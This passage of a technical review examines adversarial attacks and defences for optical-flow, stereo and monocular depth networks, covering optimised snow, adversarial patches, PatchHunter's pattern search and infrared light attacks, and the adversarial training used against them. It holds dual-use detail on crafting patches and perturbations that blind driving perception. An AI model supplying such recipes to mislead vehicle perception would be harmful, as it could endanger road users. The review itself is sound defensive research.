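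Robust FlowNetC lost more accuracy. Before fine-tuning, its clean error was 9.95 pixels on the larger images. Afterwards it was probably at least 15, because the scale of its plot starts somewhere between 15 and 20. Schrodi and colleagues don't explain why the network they had designed to resist patches performed worst after this training.

### Why robustness to faint changes says little about patches

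Faint perturbations are limited in strength and patches are limited in area, so each allows changes that the other does not. If colours run from 0 to 1, a patch of black and white stripes on a mid-grey wall changes every pixel it covers by 0.5, which is 25 times the largest change in the training above.

A network could learn to withstand faint perturbations by responding less to low-contrast detail. This might explain some of the lost accuracy, because matching a stretch of road depends on that detail. Responding less to such detail wouldn't weaken the response to black and white stripes, and might make them stand out more. Nobody seems to have tested whether fine-tuned flow networks work this way.

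*Distracting Downpour* (Schmalfuss, Mehl and Bruhn, 2023) provides direct evidence that robustness to one attack doesn't imply robustness to another. It tested six flow networks against two kinds of faint perturbation and against artificial snow with flakes optimised to mislead the network. PCFA, the stronger of the two faint attacks, limits the overall size of the perturbation rather than the change at each pixel. The table shows the average change in each network's output, in pixels, on Sintel.

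| Network | I-FGSM | PCFA | Optimised snow |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowNet2 | 7.58 | 11.77 | 16.83 |
| Robust FlowNetC | 13.69 | 13.82 | 16.28 |
| SpyNet | 5.07 | 7.83 | 9.94 |
| RAFT | 11.07 | 12.96 | 10.32 |
| GMA | 11.40 | 12.83 | 9.85 |
| FlowFormer | 12.35 | 14.68 | 7.10 |

Of all the networks, FlowFormer has the largest change under PCFA and the smallest under snow. FlowNet2 is among the most stable under faint perturbations, but snow affects it more than any other network. Robust FlowNetC is near the bottom in all three columns, and Schmalfuss and colleagues conclude that its robustness to patches doesn't transfer. They didn't test the original FlowNetC, so the redesign may still have helped somewhat.

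They attribute the snow results to accurate networks detecting the motion of individual flakes and less accurate ones spreading it over a wider area. This spreading partly resembles the way a patch disturbs FlowNetC far beyond its own edges, but Robust FlowNetC keeps the effect of a patch local and still does badly in snow.

Schrodi and colleagues don't report testing their fine-tuned networks against the adversarial patches, although they had both. They also didn't fine-tune the original FlowNetC, the network where a benefit would have been easiest to see.

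### Training with random snow

Schmalfuss and colleagues also retrained RAFT, using snow that they had not optimised. Their method places 3,000 flakes in the three-dimensional scene, where they fall, disappear behind objects and look larger when they are closer to the camera. To turn the snow into an attack, they shift the flakes slightly and alter their brightness and transparency so that the network's output moves towards zero flow. The attack minimises

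$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|\Omega|}\sum_{i\in\Omega}\|\tilde f_i\| \;+\; \sum_{t=1}^{2}\frac{\alpha_t}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\frac{\|\delta_t^{\,j}\|^2}{d_t^{\,j}},$$

where $\tilde f_i$ is the flow at pixel $i$ under attack, $N$ is the number of flakes, $\delta_t^{\,j}$ is the shift of flake $j$ before ($t = 1$) or after ($t = 2$) its fall, and $d_t^{\,j}$ is its distance from the camera. The second term keeps the flakes near their original paths. It is more lenient with distant flakes, because the same shift covers fewer pixels in the image.

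For training, they skipped the optimisation and used random snow. They started from a RAFT network already trained on synthetic images and continued its usual schedule, adding the snow to none, half or all of the frames from the "final" version of Sintel. Then they ran the attack on each of the three networks. The first two columns of results show ordinary endpoint errors on images without snow, and the others show changes in the output, all in pixels.

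| Frames with snow in training | Error, Sintel clean | Error, Sintel final | Random snow | Optimised snow | Optimised rain | Optimised sparks | Optimised fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.642 | 3.167 | 4.19 | 9.93 | 8.02 | 8.47 | 0.87 |
| Half | 1.589 | 3.155 | 0.91 | 3.76 | 5.96 | 5.68 | 0.93 |
| All | 1.551 | 3.384 | 0.83 | 3.48 | 5.61 | 5.49 | 1.04 |

Training with snow in half of the frames reduces the effect of optimised snow by 62%, even though none of the training snow was optimised. It also reduces the effect of optimised rain by 26% and of optimised sparks by 33%. The effect of optimised fog increases slightly, and that of random fog hardly changes. Snow, rain and sparks all consist of thousands of small bright particles, while the fog consists of 60 large, faint clouds. The protection therefore extends only to weather that looks similar to the training weather.

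Training with snow in half of the frames also makes the network slightly more accurate on images without weather, but snow in every frame raises the error on the final version by 7%. Neither training method needs inner attack steps, so training takes hardly any longer than usual.

These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than it looks. The attack ran on scenes from Sintel's training set. All three networks had trained on these scenes, but only the snow-trained ones had seen them with snow, although the flakes were different. A stronger attack of the same kind may also exist. In a separate experiment with grey particles, Schmalfuss and colleagues compared adjusting everything in small steps with adjusting only brightness and transparency in steps 100 times larger. The second attack did more damage to three of the six networks. RAFT wasn't one of the three, but nobody has tested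 the retrained RAFT against an attack that combines large steps for brightness with small steps for position.

Optimisation still gives the attacker an advantage. Training with snow in half of the frames reduces the effect of random snow by 78% and of optimised snow by 62%. The gap was wider for the object detector that Lee and colleagues trained on fixed patches, which improved greatly on ordinary obstructions but hardly at all on new optimised patches.

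Random examples worked much better for snow than for patches because an attacker can change each value further in a patch. Schmalfuss and colleagues report that people can't distinguish optimised snow from random snow, so a network trained on random snow has already seen something very similar. An optimised patch can look completely different from random noise, and image classifiers trained on noise patches gained little on one of the two datasets that Rao and colleagues tried. The number of values the attacker can adjust doesn't explain the difference, because it is about 24,000 for snow (3,000 flakes with eight values each) and about 24,500 for the colours of a round patch 102 pixels across.

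FlowFormer fits this explanation. It was trained on images with random noise, yet in the table of attacks above, faint optimised perturbations change its output more than RAFT's. Training a flow network on images with random patches would probably help against ordinary stickers and posters, but it is much less likely to help against optimised patches.

### A defence without retraining

An engineer who can't retrain a network could instead change how it processes each image. Lao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Stochastic Resonance of Latent Ensembles*, shift the image by a few pixels in every direction, compute features for each shifted copy, shift the features back into alignment and average them:

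$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{g_i}\big(\phi(g_i(x))\big), \qquad N = (2d+1)^2.$$

Here $g_i$ is a shift of up to $d$ pixels in each direction, $\phi$ is the part of the network that computes features, and $A_{g_i}$ undoes the shift. With $d = 3$, the network computes features for 49 copies. In RAFT, the averaging happens before the matching, so the computationally intensive comparison of the two frames runs only once.

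The idea is that a faint perturbation depends on the exact alignment of pixels, so it should disturb each shifted copy differently. If the 49 disturbances were uncorrelated and equally large, averaging would reduce them to about a seventh of their size. In an image classifier, Lao and colleagues measured average correlations of between 0.09 and 0.41, depending on the layer. With a correlation of $\rho$ between every pair, the remaining fraction is

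$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (N-1)\rho}{N}},$$

which is about 0.56 for $\rho = 0.3$. More copies would barely improve on this.

For optical flow, Lao and colleagues tested RAFT on DAVIS, a collection of real videos, using FGSM and ten steps of PGD. The attacks changed only the first frame, where they could alter every pixel by up to 10/256, about twice the highest limit in Schrodi and colleagues' training. The defence undid at most 29.2% of the increase in endpoint error, compared with 71.9% for stereo matching. DAVIS has no ground-truth flow, so the endpoint error was presumably measured against RAFT's own output on the clean frames.

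The defence recovered 7.5% of the accuracy lost to unoptimised snow and 3.7% of that lost to rain. Training with random snow did far better on snow, although that experiment used different images and a different measure. For faint perturbations, the defence cannot be compared fairly with Schrodi and colleagues' fine-tuning. The averaging method has the advantage of leaving the network's weights unchanged, and an engineer can add it to a network that has already had adversarial training. Lao and colleagues did this with image classifiers and obtained further gains.

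Lao and colleagues don't report an attack on RAFT that takes the defence into account. They did run one on image classifiers, computing gradients through every shifted copy. Under a 100-step attack, an adversarially trained classifier was right on 46.4% of images without the defence and 55.2% with it. The adaptive attack lowered the second figure to 52.4%, so most of the gain remained. They also argue that adaptive attacks are impractical because they need 10.6 gigabytes of memory for one small image. This argument is weak because many ordinary graphics processors have more memory than that, and an attacker could use less by sampling a few shifts at random at each step.

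No one has tested this defence against patches on flow networks, and it would probably fail. Ranjan and colleagues optimised their patches over random locations in the image, so the patches still work when they move by much more than three pixels. A shift leaves the patch intact, and realigning the features puts nearly the same disturbance back in the same place, so averaging the 49 disturbances removes very little.

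### A physical attack that uses light

None of these training sets includes the infrared attack that You and colleagues published in July 2026, which makes an object's estimated motion partly disappear. They tested it on RAFT and PWC-Net. They attached nine infrared lights to a plastic plate, moved it along a small indoor track at speeds of 6 to 33 centimetres per second, and filmed it at 30 frames per second from 30 to 120 centimetres away. They also varied the room's brightness.

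You et al. don't report endpoint errors. One of their scores measures how blank the estimated flow field is, with 1 meaning that the network detects no motion. When RAFT refined its estimate 12 times, the score was 0.820 without the attack and 0.919 with it, so the attack closed more than half of the gap between the score and 1. For the tests of speed and distance, they give only the scores under attack. Those scores fall as the plate moves faster, but this could simply be because a faster object produces more flow.

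The experiment shows an effect on a small plate at close range, which doesn't establish that the attack would work on a vehicle in traffic. You et al. also didn't test a retrained or otherwise defended network, so we don't know whether any of the training above would help. Neither faint perturbations nor artificial snow contains a light source fixed to a moving object, and the results for fog give little reason to expect much protection against something that looks so different.

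### The missing experiment with patches

Little has been published on defending optical flow. Lao and colleagues note that the field has no standard benchmark for defences, and the patch defences that Scheurer and colleagues defeated don't involve retraining. A study of flow networks trained on adversarial patches may exist in a neighbouring field, such as visual odometry (estimating a camera's path from its images).

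One reason for the gap may be that patches do little harm to most flow networks. In Scheurer and colleagues' examples, almost all the networks treat the patch as an object and correctly output zero motion for it. Training can't improve much on that, and it can't recover the parts of the scene that the patch hides.

The experiment would be more informative on a network that is vulnerable to patches. FlowNetC is the obvious choice, and the weakened RAFT that Schrodi and colleagues built would be a more modern one. The tester would fine-tune one copy on clean images, one on a fixed collection of patches and one on patches recomputed during training, then test each copy on the stripes and on new patches optimised against it. If the copy trained on recomputed patches resisted the new patches but the copy trained on fixed patches didn't, that would show recomputing was worth the extra computation.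 If all three failed on the stripes, the weakness would lie in the small receptive field, and the engineer would have to change the architecture.

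## Training stereo networks against patches, and testing them on new ones

The experiment missing for optical flow has been done for stereo matching. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three stereo networks on images with patches, then searched for new patches that would mislead the fine-tuned networks. The new patches did much less harm than the original patches had done before fine-tuning, but much more than the patches used in fine-tuning did afterward.

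### What carries over from stereo to optical flow

Like a flow network, a stereo network computes features for two images and looks for the best match between them, so a pattern that matches in many places is a problem for both. Some flow and stereo architectures are nearly the same. RAFT-Stereo, one of the three networks that Liu and colleagues retrained, is adapted from RAFT, and their study also includes Unimatch, which estimates flow, disparity and depth with one design.

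A stereo network searches for matches only along one row, usually over disparities of up to 192 pixels, while a flow network searches in two dimensions. If a small shape appears several times in a column of a patch but only once in each row, a flow network can confuse the copies, whereas a stereo network never compares them.

The two cameras also take their pictures at the same moment, so a patch can't move, turn or leave the scene between the two images. Its disparity depends only on its position relative to the cameras. Training a flow network requires varying the patch's motion too, so there are more cases to cover. In *Towards Adversarially Robust and Domain Generalizable Stereo Matching*, Cheng, Healey and Wu (2021) consider optical flow inherently easier to attack than stereo. If they are right, training that works for stereo may still be too weak for flow.

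### A search over patterns

Liu and colleagues first made ordinary patches, optimised pixel by pixel, for each of nine stereo networks. They scored the patches with D1-all, which in their study is the fraction of pixels under the patch whose disparity is off by more than 3 pixels and more than 5% of the true value. Most patches worked well on the network they were made for and badly on the other eight. D1-all was below 0.1 for 85% to 100% of the 72 combinations of a patch and a network it wasn't made for, depending on which stage of the network the patch targeted.

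Their own attack, PatchHunter, describes a patch by nine attributes instead of optimising its pixels. The attributes include the patch's shape, colours and texture, whether it has holes that show the background, whether one small block repeats across it, and how sharp its edges are. Each attribute has a few options, which gives about 44,000 distinct patterns.

A small neural network chooses one option for each attribute of the patch. The program draws the patch, pastes it into random image pairs from the KITTI training set, runs the stereo network and uses the D1-all score as a reward. Choices that cause large errors become more likely in later trials. The search only needs the stereo network's output, so it also works when gradients are unavailable or misleading.

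On KITTI test images, the best pattern for each of the nine networks scored between 0.62 and 0.90. Seven of these patterns had closely spaced holes, eight had a repeated block and eight had sharp edges. Liu and colleagues suggest that the repeated blocks create false matches. Later layers correct such matches by assuming that neighbouring pixels have similar disparities, an assumption the holes may undermine.

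In *DepthVanish*, Xing, Cao and colleagues (2025) arrived at a similar design in a different way. They placed a patch 7 metres from the cameras and had RAFT-Stereo estimate its distance. The estimate was 7.1 metres when the patch repeated one texture, and 14.1 metres when they added regular gaps between the copies. Repetition alone does little to RAFT-Stereo, much as plain stripes do little to RAFT in most places. Xing and colleagues didn't retrain any networks, but their results suggest that training a network only on plain repetition would miss the more harmful patterns.

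### Training on a family of patterns

Liu and colleagues then used their findings about the patterns to train stereo networks. For every update, the program drew a new patch with closely spaced holes, a repeated block and sharp edges, and picked the other six attributes at random. Based on the number of options for the three fixed attributes, these patches cover about one eighteenth of all combinations, or very roughly 2,400 patterns. The team fine-tuned PSMNet (a stereo network from 2018), RAFT-Stereo and Mocha (from 2024) for 6,000 updates, using one image pair per update.

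After this patch augmentation, Liu and colleagues ran PatchHunter again on each retrained network. The table shows D1-all.

| Patches in the test | PSMNet | RAFT-Stereo | Mocha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best pattern, before training | 0.842 | 0.858 | 0.896 |
| No patch, after training | 0.023 | 0.055 | 0.047 |
| Patterns found before training, after training | 0.019 | 0.009 | 0.052 |
| Patterns found anew, after training | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.285 |

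After training, the networks handle the known patterns about as well as ordinary scenery, and RAFT-Stereo makes fewer errors on them than on clean images. The new patterns score 60% to 68% lower than the best patterns did before training, but the networks still get about 30% of the pixels under them wrong.

That is a much better result than Lee and colleagues obtained with their object detector, which missed almost as many objects with new patches after training as it had before. One likely reason is that their detector saw less variety, having trained on 50 patches. Another is that PatchHunter can only combine a fixed set of attributes, so once the network has learned to resist the strongest combinations, only weaker ones remain. An attacker who optimises pixels can produce any pattern.

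It's therefore unclear how much of the gain on new patterns comes from better matching. The new pattern for PSMNet has a chessboard texture and widely spaced holes, but the recipe produced only closely spaced holes. Liu and colleagues don't report how well this pattern works against the original PSMNet. If it scored 0.337 there too, training gave no protection against it, and the whole improvement comes from the attacker losing its best options.

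Some evidence suggests that the improvement is real. The best pattern against the original Mocha had no holes, so the recipe can't have produced it. The retrained Mocha still gets only about 5% of the pixels under the old patterns wrong, and presumably this pattern was one of them. In outdoor tests on networks that had not been retrained, widely spaced holes also did nearly as much harm as closely spaced ones, with scores of 0.585 and 0.628. On KITTI, however, changing the holes clearly weakened the pattern made for PSMNet. Running the new patterns on the original networks would settle whether the improvement is real, and would take almost no work.

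A different search method might also find more harmful patterns. When Liu and colleagues replaced theirs with a genetic algorithm, the best score against the original PSMNet rose slightly, from 0.842 to 0.863, but the best score against another network, LightStereo, fell from 0.796 to 0.667. Evidently, a single search can miss patterns that are much more harmful than the ones it finds.

### What the test leaves out

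D1-all counts wrong pixels without measuring how wrong they are. With the cameras from the first section (focal length 700 pixels, half a metre apart) and a patch 17.5 metres away, a pixel counts as wrong if the network places it closer than about 15.2 metres or farther than about 20.6 metres. Estimates of 21 and 200 metres therefore count the same, although only the second would make an obstacle practically disappear. Liu and colleagues report endpoint errors for the original networks but not for the retrained ones.

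They also counted errors only under the patch, so the results don't show whether a patch disturbs the rest of the disparity map. For FlowNetC, most of the damage was outside the patch. The patches are large, covering about 9.4% of the image, compared with 1.7% for a round 102-pixel patch in the flow experiments.

The retrained networks were never exposed to a patch optimised pixel by pixel, although such a patch had scored 0.696 on the original PSMNet. This is the most important omission, because pixel optimisation is not limited to PatchHunter's list of attributes. Liu and colleagues warn that even if training covered every attribute on the list, an attacker could add new ones.

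They also stopped after one round. A trainer could add the new patterns to the augmentation, fine-tune again and rerun the attack. If the score dropped towards the clean error over several rounds, patch augmentation might be enough against this kind of attack. If it stayed near 0.3, the attacker would keep finding new patterns that work.

The effect on clean accuracy is also uncertain, because Liu and colleagues don't give clean errors from before the training. PSMNet probably lost little accuracy, since its error of 2.3% is close to the 2.32% on the KITTI leaderboard. RAFT-Stereo and Mocha are newer and normally more accurate than PSMNet, yet their clean errors here are about twice as high. Fine-tuning may have made them worse at ordinary stereo matching, although the leaderboard uses a different evaluation.

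### Adversarial training that broke the networks

PatchHunter is too slow for the inner loop of adversarial training, so Liu and colleagues used PGD there, aiming to disrupt feature matching. They kept the learning rate and number of updates from the augmentation experiment.

PSMNet and RAFT-Stereo became unusable, and lowering the learning rate tenfold didn't fix this. Mocha still worked on clean images but remained vulnerable to the patterns that PatchHunter had found before training. Liu and colleagues show these outcomes in example images but give no error figures.

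Liu and colleagues conclude that PGD-based adversarial training fails to defeat PatchHunter. This isn't surprising for Mocha, because the 20 inner steps were too small to draw sharp, repeated blocks. Unless the patches carried over from one update to the next, Mocha never trained on anything like PatchHunter's patterns. Liu and colleagues don't say whether Mocha learned to resist new PGD patches, so we can't rule out that the training had no effect.

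The collapse of the other two networks is harder to explain. The learning rate and batch size can't be the only cause, because patch augmentation worked with the same settings. The attack's objective may have contributed. The attack disrupted the features used for matching, rather than raising the loss that training lowers, and the networks were then trained to predict correct disparities from those features. The networks may also have trained on attacked images alone, since each update used only one image pair and the paper doesn't mention clean pairs.

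Two earlier groups adversarially fine-tuned PSMNet, and it remained accurate both times. This makes a limit of the method itself a less convincing explanation for the loss of accuracy here.

### Earlier training on faint perturbations

In *Stereopagnosia*, Wong, Mundhra and Soatto (2020) were the first to fine-tune stereo networks on adversarial images. They attacked PSMNet and two other networks with FGSM, the one-step gradient attack, changing every pixel of both images by up to 0.02. This raised PSMNet's D1-all, counted here over the whole image, from 3.27% to 97.33%. They then fine-tuned PSMNet on clean and perturbed versions of 160 KITTI pairs, using perturbations made for the network before fine-tuning, and tested it on 40 other pairs.

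The retrained PSMNet had an error of 2.74% under perturbations made for the original network and 13.84% under new ones made for its new weights. For the retrained DeepPruner, the errors were 3.33% and 21.39%. Stereo researchers had evidence as early as 2020 that testing a retrained network on known attacks can make it look several times more robust than it is.

This gap disappeared after training on weaker perturbations, limited to 0.002. After this training, PSMNet's error was 27.03% under known strong perturbations and 23.74% under new ones. DeepPruner's error under new strong perturbations was 13.01% after training on weak perturbations and 21.39% after training on strong ones. Wong and colleagues suspect that training on strong perturbations makes a network overfit to their brightness patterns.

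In Schrodi and colleagues' experiments with optical flow, by contrast, training at 0.002 gave no significant protection at 0.02. This may reflect a difference between the two tasks, but the tests also differed. Schrodi and colleagues used I-FGSM, while Wong and colleagues attacked the retrained networks only with FGSM. I-FGSM, which had raised the original PSMNet's error to 100%, might have undone much of the improvement.

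Accuracy on clean images fell less than in the flow experiments. Wong and colleagues also fine-tuned each network on clean images alone, a comparison the flow study lacks. Compared with these networks, the ones trained on the strongest perturbations had a clean error only about 0.4 percentage points higher. Wong and colleagues attribute the small difference to stereo geometry. Where a surface has distinctive texture, the two images alone determine the disparity, so the network needs what it has learned mainly for other areas. The same argument should apply to flow, at least for points visible in both frames, so it doesn't explain why RAFT lost so much more accuracy.

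Cheng and colleagues also fine-tuned PSMNet and two newer networks, GANet and LEAStereo. For training, they used three steps of PGD and let the attack change the left and right images separately. For the test, they required the attack to change each visible point by the same amount in both images, as a real change to a surface would. The test attack took 20 steps and could change a pixel by up to 0.06. The table shows the percentage of pixels with a disparity error of more than 3 pixels. The last row gives the results for a network that Cheng and colleagues designed.

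| Network | Clean, ordinary training | Clean, adversarial fine-tuning | Attacked, ordinary training | Attacked, adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0.16 | 0.66 | 83.68 | 3.08 |
| GANet | 0.10 | 0.63 | 68.70 | 3.76 |
| LEAStereo | 0.42 | 0.99 | 63.61 | 5.59 |
| Cheng and colleagues' network | 0.27 | 0.52 | 6.17 | 2.00 |

The fine-tuning protected the networks against an attack that was longer than the one used in training and had a different constraint. The figures are better than they would be on new images, because the tests used KITTI's training images, which the networks had already seen. They still show that PSMNet can remain usable after adversarial fine-tuning.

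### The same networks with a patch in view

Cheng and colleagues then tested all of these networks on patches. They chose ten scenes with a flat surface, placed a 40 × 40 pixel patch on the surface and optimised the patch for 100 steps against each network. The patch had the same disparity as the surface beneath it.

The adversarially fine-tuned versions of PSMNet, GANet and LEAStereo did poorly, while Cheng and colleagues' own network was barely affected, even without adversarial fine-tuning. They measured the errors over the whole image and published them only as a chart. A 40 × 40 patch fills about 0.3% of a full KITTI image, or 1.7% of the smaller crop from their other tests, so any rise larger than that must include errors outside the patch.

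On faint whole-image perturbations, the fine-tuned PSMNet had an error of 3.08%, about half the 6.17% of Cheng and colleagues' network before adversarial fine-tuning. Someone who tested only these perturbations would therefore have chosen PSMNet, even though it did worse on patches.

Cheng and colleagues see this as a sign that adversarial training overfits to certain types of attack. Their experiment supports that for the training they used, which included no patches. Faint whole-image perturbations also have little in common with patches. When Xing and colleagues used the perturbations from earlier stereo attacks as patches, the average D1 error stayed below 9% for all five networks they tried. A network's failure on patches after training on faint perturbations is therefore weak evidence of how it would do after training on patches.

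Together with PSMNet's survival in both studies, this makes Liu and colleagues' failed adversarial training look more like a problem with one setup than a limit of the method. A better attempt would include clean images in every batch, take larger steps and attack the final disparity. It could also optimise a small block and tile it across the patch, as Liu and colleagues did in their attack experiments. Their tiled patches worked on other networks far more often than ordinary pixel-optimised ones, with the share of combinations scoring below 0.1 falling from at least 85% to between 19% and 29%. Tiling adds almost no computation to the inner loop, and it would expose the network to the repeated patterns it needs to learn about.

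### Matching without learned features

Cheng and colleagues' own network avoids learned features when it compares the two images. It uses the census transform, a classical method that records only whether each pixel in a small window is at least as bright as the pixel at the centre. For a centre pixel $u$ and a neighbour $v$, the recorded bit is

$$b(u, v) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } I(v) \ge I(u), \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

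The network compares two windows by computing the share of bits that differ, and it does this for nine window sizes, from 3 × 3 to 11 × 11 pixels. Learned layers then combine these values with features from the left image to produce the disparity map.

A faint perturbation can't easily change these bits. If the centre has a brightness of 100 and a neighbour 140, an attack that can change each pixel by 15 levels can shrink the difference to 10 but can't reverse it. A patch can contain any colours, so it isn't limited in this way. But a printed patch looks the same to both cameras, so away from its edges the two correctly matched windows still have identical bits, and the attacker can't make the correct match look bad.

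On a striped patch, wrong matches can still look as good as the correct one, because an 11-pixel window fits on the patch even more easily than FlowNetC's 31-pixel receptive field. The layers after the matching would have to find the correct match from the surroundings. Liu and colleagues tried one of PatchHunter's patterns on three older stereo programs that use no learned features. In their example images, the disparities under the patch are severely distorted for all three programs, so hand-made features are evidently not enough by themselves.

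The attack that Cheng and colleagues used may also have been too weak for their own network. A comparison has no useful gradient, so they replaced it with a steep curve, a sigmoid with a constant of 100,000. If the constant multiplies the difference between two pixels, as their description implies, a difference of one brightness level in 255 becomes

$$\frac{100{,}000}{255} \approx 392,$$

and at that value the curve is flat for all practical purposes. The attack would then get almost no information about how to change most of the pixels. It wasn't completely blind, since it raised the error from 0.32% to 8.05% for a version of the network in which gradients had no other path. But a gentler curve, or the trick of letting gradients pass through a threshold unchanged, might have produced far stronger patches.

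The redesigned network also generalizes better from synthetic to real images. After training only on synthetic images, it gets 6.31% of KITTI 2015 pixels wrong, compared with 31.55% for PSMNet and 10.48% for GANet. On the KITTI leaderboard, where networks may train on KITTI images first, its error is 2.39%, slightly above PSMNet's 2.32% and well above LEAStereo's 1.65%. In the 2022 conference version, *Revisiting Non-Parametric Matching Cost Volumes for Robust and Generalizable Stereo Matching*, Cheng, Wu and Healey question whether stereo networks trained from scratch really learn to match well.

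Berger, Agrawal and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about architecture in *Stereoscopic Universal Perturbations across Different Architectures and Datasets* (2022). They made a single pair of faint perturbations that misleads a stereo network on any image pair in a dataset. Building networks from more robust components reduced the effect of such attacks by up to 60.5%, which they say rivals adversarial fine-tuning and takes less computation. These perturbations cover the whole image, so the result has the same limits for patches as the earlier ones.

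In Cheng and colleagues' table, the redesigned network with adversarial fine-tuning has the lowest error under attack, so an engineer can use both approaches together. The obvious next step is to test that network against PatchHunter. PatchHunter's search needs no gradients, so a flat curve can't hinder it, and its patterns contain the repetition that the census transform can't resolve.

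## Training depth networks against physical patches

A single-camera depth network estimates the distance to every pixel of one photograph from learned cues, probably such things as the apparent size of a car or the point where its wheels touch the road. The network has no second image to match, so a patch can't produce false matches but can imitate or spoil the cues. In *Adversarial Patch Attacks on Monocular Depth Estimation Networks*, Yamanaka, Matsumoto and colleagues (2020) placed printed patterns in real scenes and made networks misjudge the distance to the area around the patterns.

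Monocular depth networks are a useful comparison for optical flow because researchers often train them on pairs of images. The depth estimated from one camera's image has to be consistent with a second camera's image, so nobody needs to measure the true depth. Zhiyuan Cheng's group (not the Cheng behind the census-transform stereo network) built an adversarial training method on this idea. *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method, and *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2024) added further experiments.

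### Reconstruction as a training signal

The two cameras from the first section have a focal length of 700 pixels and are half a metre apart, so a car 10 metres away has a disparity of 35 pixels. The network receives only the left image. If it outputs 10 metres, the program reconstructs the car by fetching each of its pixels from 35 columns further left in the right image, and the result nearly matches the left image. If the network outputs 16 metres, the program fetches the pixels from only 22 columns away, and the reconstructed car is distorted.

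Let $I_t$ be the image the network sees (the target view), $I_s$ the other image (the source view), $f$ the focal length, $B$ the distance between the cameras and $D$ the estimated depth. For a left target and a right source, the reconstruction is

$$I_{s\to t}(u, v) = I_s\!\left(u - \frac{fB}{D(u,v)},\; v\right).$$

Ordinary training changes the weights to make $I_{s\to t}$ resemble $I_t$. In the adversarial version, the network receives an attacked image $I'_t$, but the two images in the comparison stay clean:

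$$\min_\theta\; pe\big(I_t,\, I_{s\to t}\big), \qquad D = M_\theta(I'_t),$$

where $M_\theta$ is the depth network and $pe$ measures how much two images differ. The attack can only raise the loss by changing the depth. This also avoids the ambiguity of reconstructing a striped patch, because the stripes are in the network's input but never in the images that the loss compares.

The signal is weaker for distant objects. Moving a car from 10 to 16 metres changes its disparity by 13 pixels, but moving it from 30 to 36 metres changes it by only 2.

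### One training step

The method requires the same object to appear in both views, at a plausible size and position. Cheng and colleagues treat the object as a flat board with a photograph of a car's rear on it, so they don't need a 3D model or a rendering engine.

1. Cut the car out of its photograph, including its shadow, and give the board the car's real width and height.
2. Draw a distance $z_c$ between 5 and 10 metres and a viewing angle $\alpha$ between −30 and 30 degrees.
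3. Compute where each point of the board lies in space. A point $X$ metres to the side of the centre and $Y$ metres below it has the coordinates $(X\cos\alpha,\; Y,\; z_c + X\sin\alpha)$.
4. Project these points into both cameras and paste the car into a pair of street images from KITTI.
5. Change some of the car's pixels in the target view so that the current network places the car as far away as possible.
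6. Estimate depth from the attacked view, reconstruct the clean target view and update the weights.

With the cameras described above, a car 1.8 metres wide, seen straight on from 7 metres, is 180 pixels wide and has a disparity of 50 pixels. If the trainer gets this geometry wrong, the network learns from inconsistent views. When Cheng and colleagues deliberately halved the distance between the cameras used in step 4, the trained network blurred the car's outline in its depth maps.

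The attack in step 5 minimises the squared reciprocal of the estimated depth, averaged over random backgrounds, distances and angles. The perturbation therefore has to work from many viewpoints, as a printed patch must.

### Limiting the number of changed pixels

Most adversarial training limits how much each pixel may change (an $L_\infty$ bound). Cheng and colleagues instead let the attacker change up to a tenth of the object's pixels to any colour (an $L_0$ bound). With colours from 0 to 1, an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.1 allows the same total change but limits each pixel to a tenth of the full range, whereas the $L_0$ bound lets the attacker turn a black pixel white.

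Counting changed pixels gives no useful gradient, so they use a smooth substitute. Each pixel has a positive part $b_p$ and a negative part $b_n$, and its colour changes by

$$\delta = \mathrm{clip}(b_p, 0, 1) - \mathrm{clip}(b_n, 0, 1).$$

For each pixel, the attacker pays roughly

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(b_p/\gamma) + 1\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(b_n/\gamma) + 1\big),$$

with a small constant $\gamma$. If both parts are well below zero, the pixel keeps its colour and costs almost nothing. Once $b_p$ is clearly above zero, the cost is close to 1 however large the change. The optimisation therefore tends to leave a pixel alone or change it drastically.

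The bound doesn't require the changed pixels to be next to each other. Any patch that covers a tenth of the car satisfies it, but so do scattered dots, so an optimiser may produce patterns of dots that no one would print.

### The main experiment

Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned the published weights of two networks, Monodepth2 and DepthHints. Three passes over KITTI took about 10 hours on one GPU. They compared their reconstruction loss with two alternatives. One used the original network's clean output as pseudo-labels. The other, a form of contrastive learning, trained the encoder to produce similar features for clean and attacked images. With each method, they trained one version using the $L_0$ attack and one using PGD, limited to changes of 0.1 per pixel.

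The tests pasted the car into 100 random scenes at 5 to 30 metres and used new attacks computed against each network. The figures below are the average changes in Monodepth2's output, in metres, not its errors against the true depth.

| Test attack | Original | $L_0$, reconstruction | $L_0$, pseudo-labels | PGD, reconstruction | PGD, pseudo-labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 of pixels | 4.71 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
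| 1/10 of pixels | 6.08 | 0.25 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 1/3 of pixels | 9.99 | 0.52 | 2.08 | 4.32 | 4.09 |
| All pixels, up to 0.1 | 11.68 | 1.53 | 2.53 | 1.38 | 1.64 |
| All pixels, up to 0.2 | 17.10 | 3.46 | 6.14 | 3.81 | 5.04 |
| Patch | 2.71 | 0.39 | 1.35 | 0.40 | 0.84 |

In their main result, Cheng and colleagues reduce the error from 6.08 to 0.25 metres, compared with 1.18 metres for the supervised baseline. That baseline trained on PGD perturbations, so it differs from their method in both the attack and the supervision used in training. With the same $L_0$ attack, training on pseudo-labels gives an error of 0.94 metres, and training on true depth labels gives 0.75. Training on reconstruction still does much better, but by a smaller margin than the comparison with the baseline suggests.

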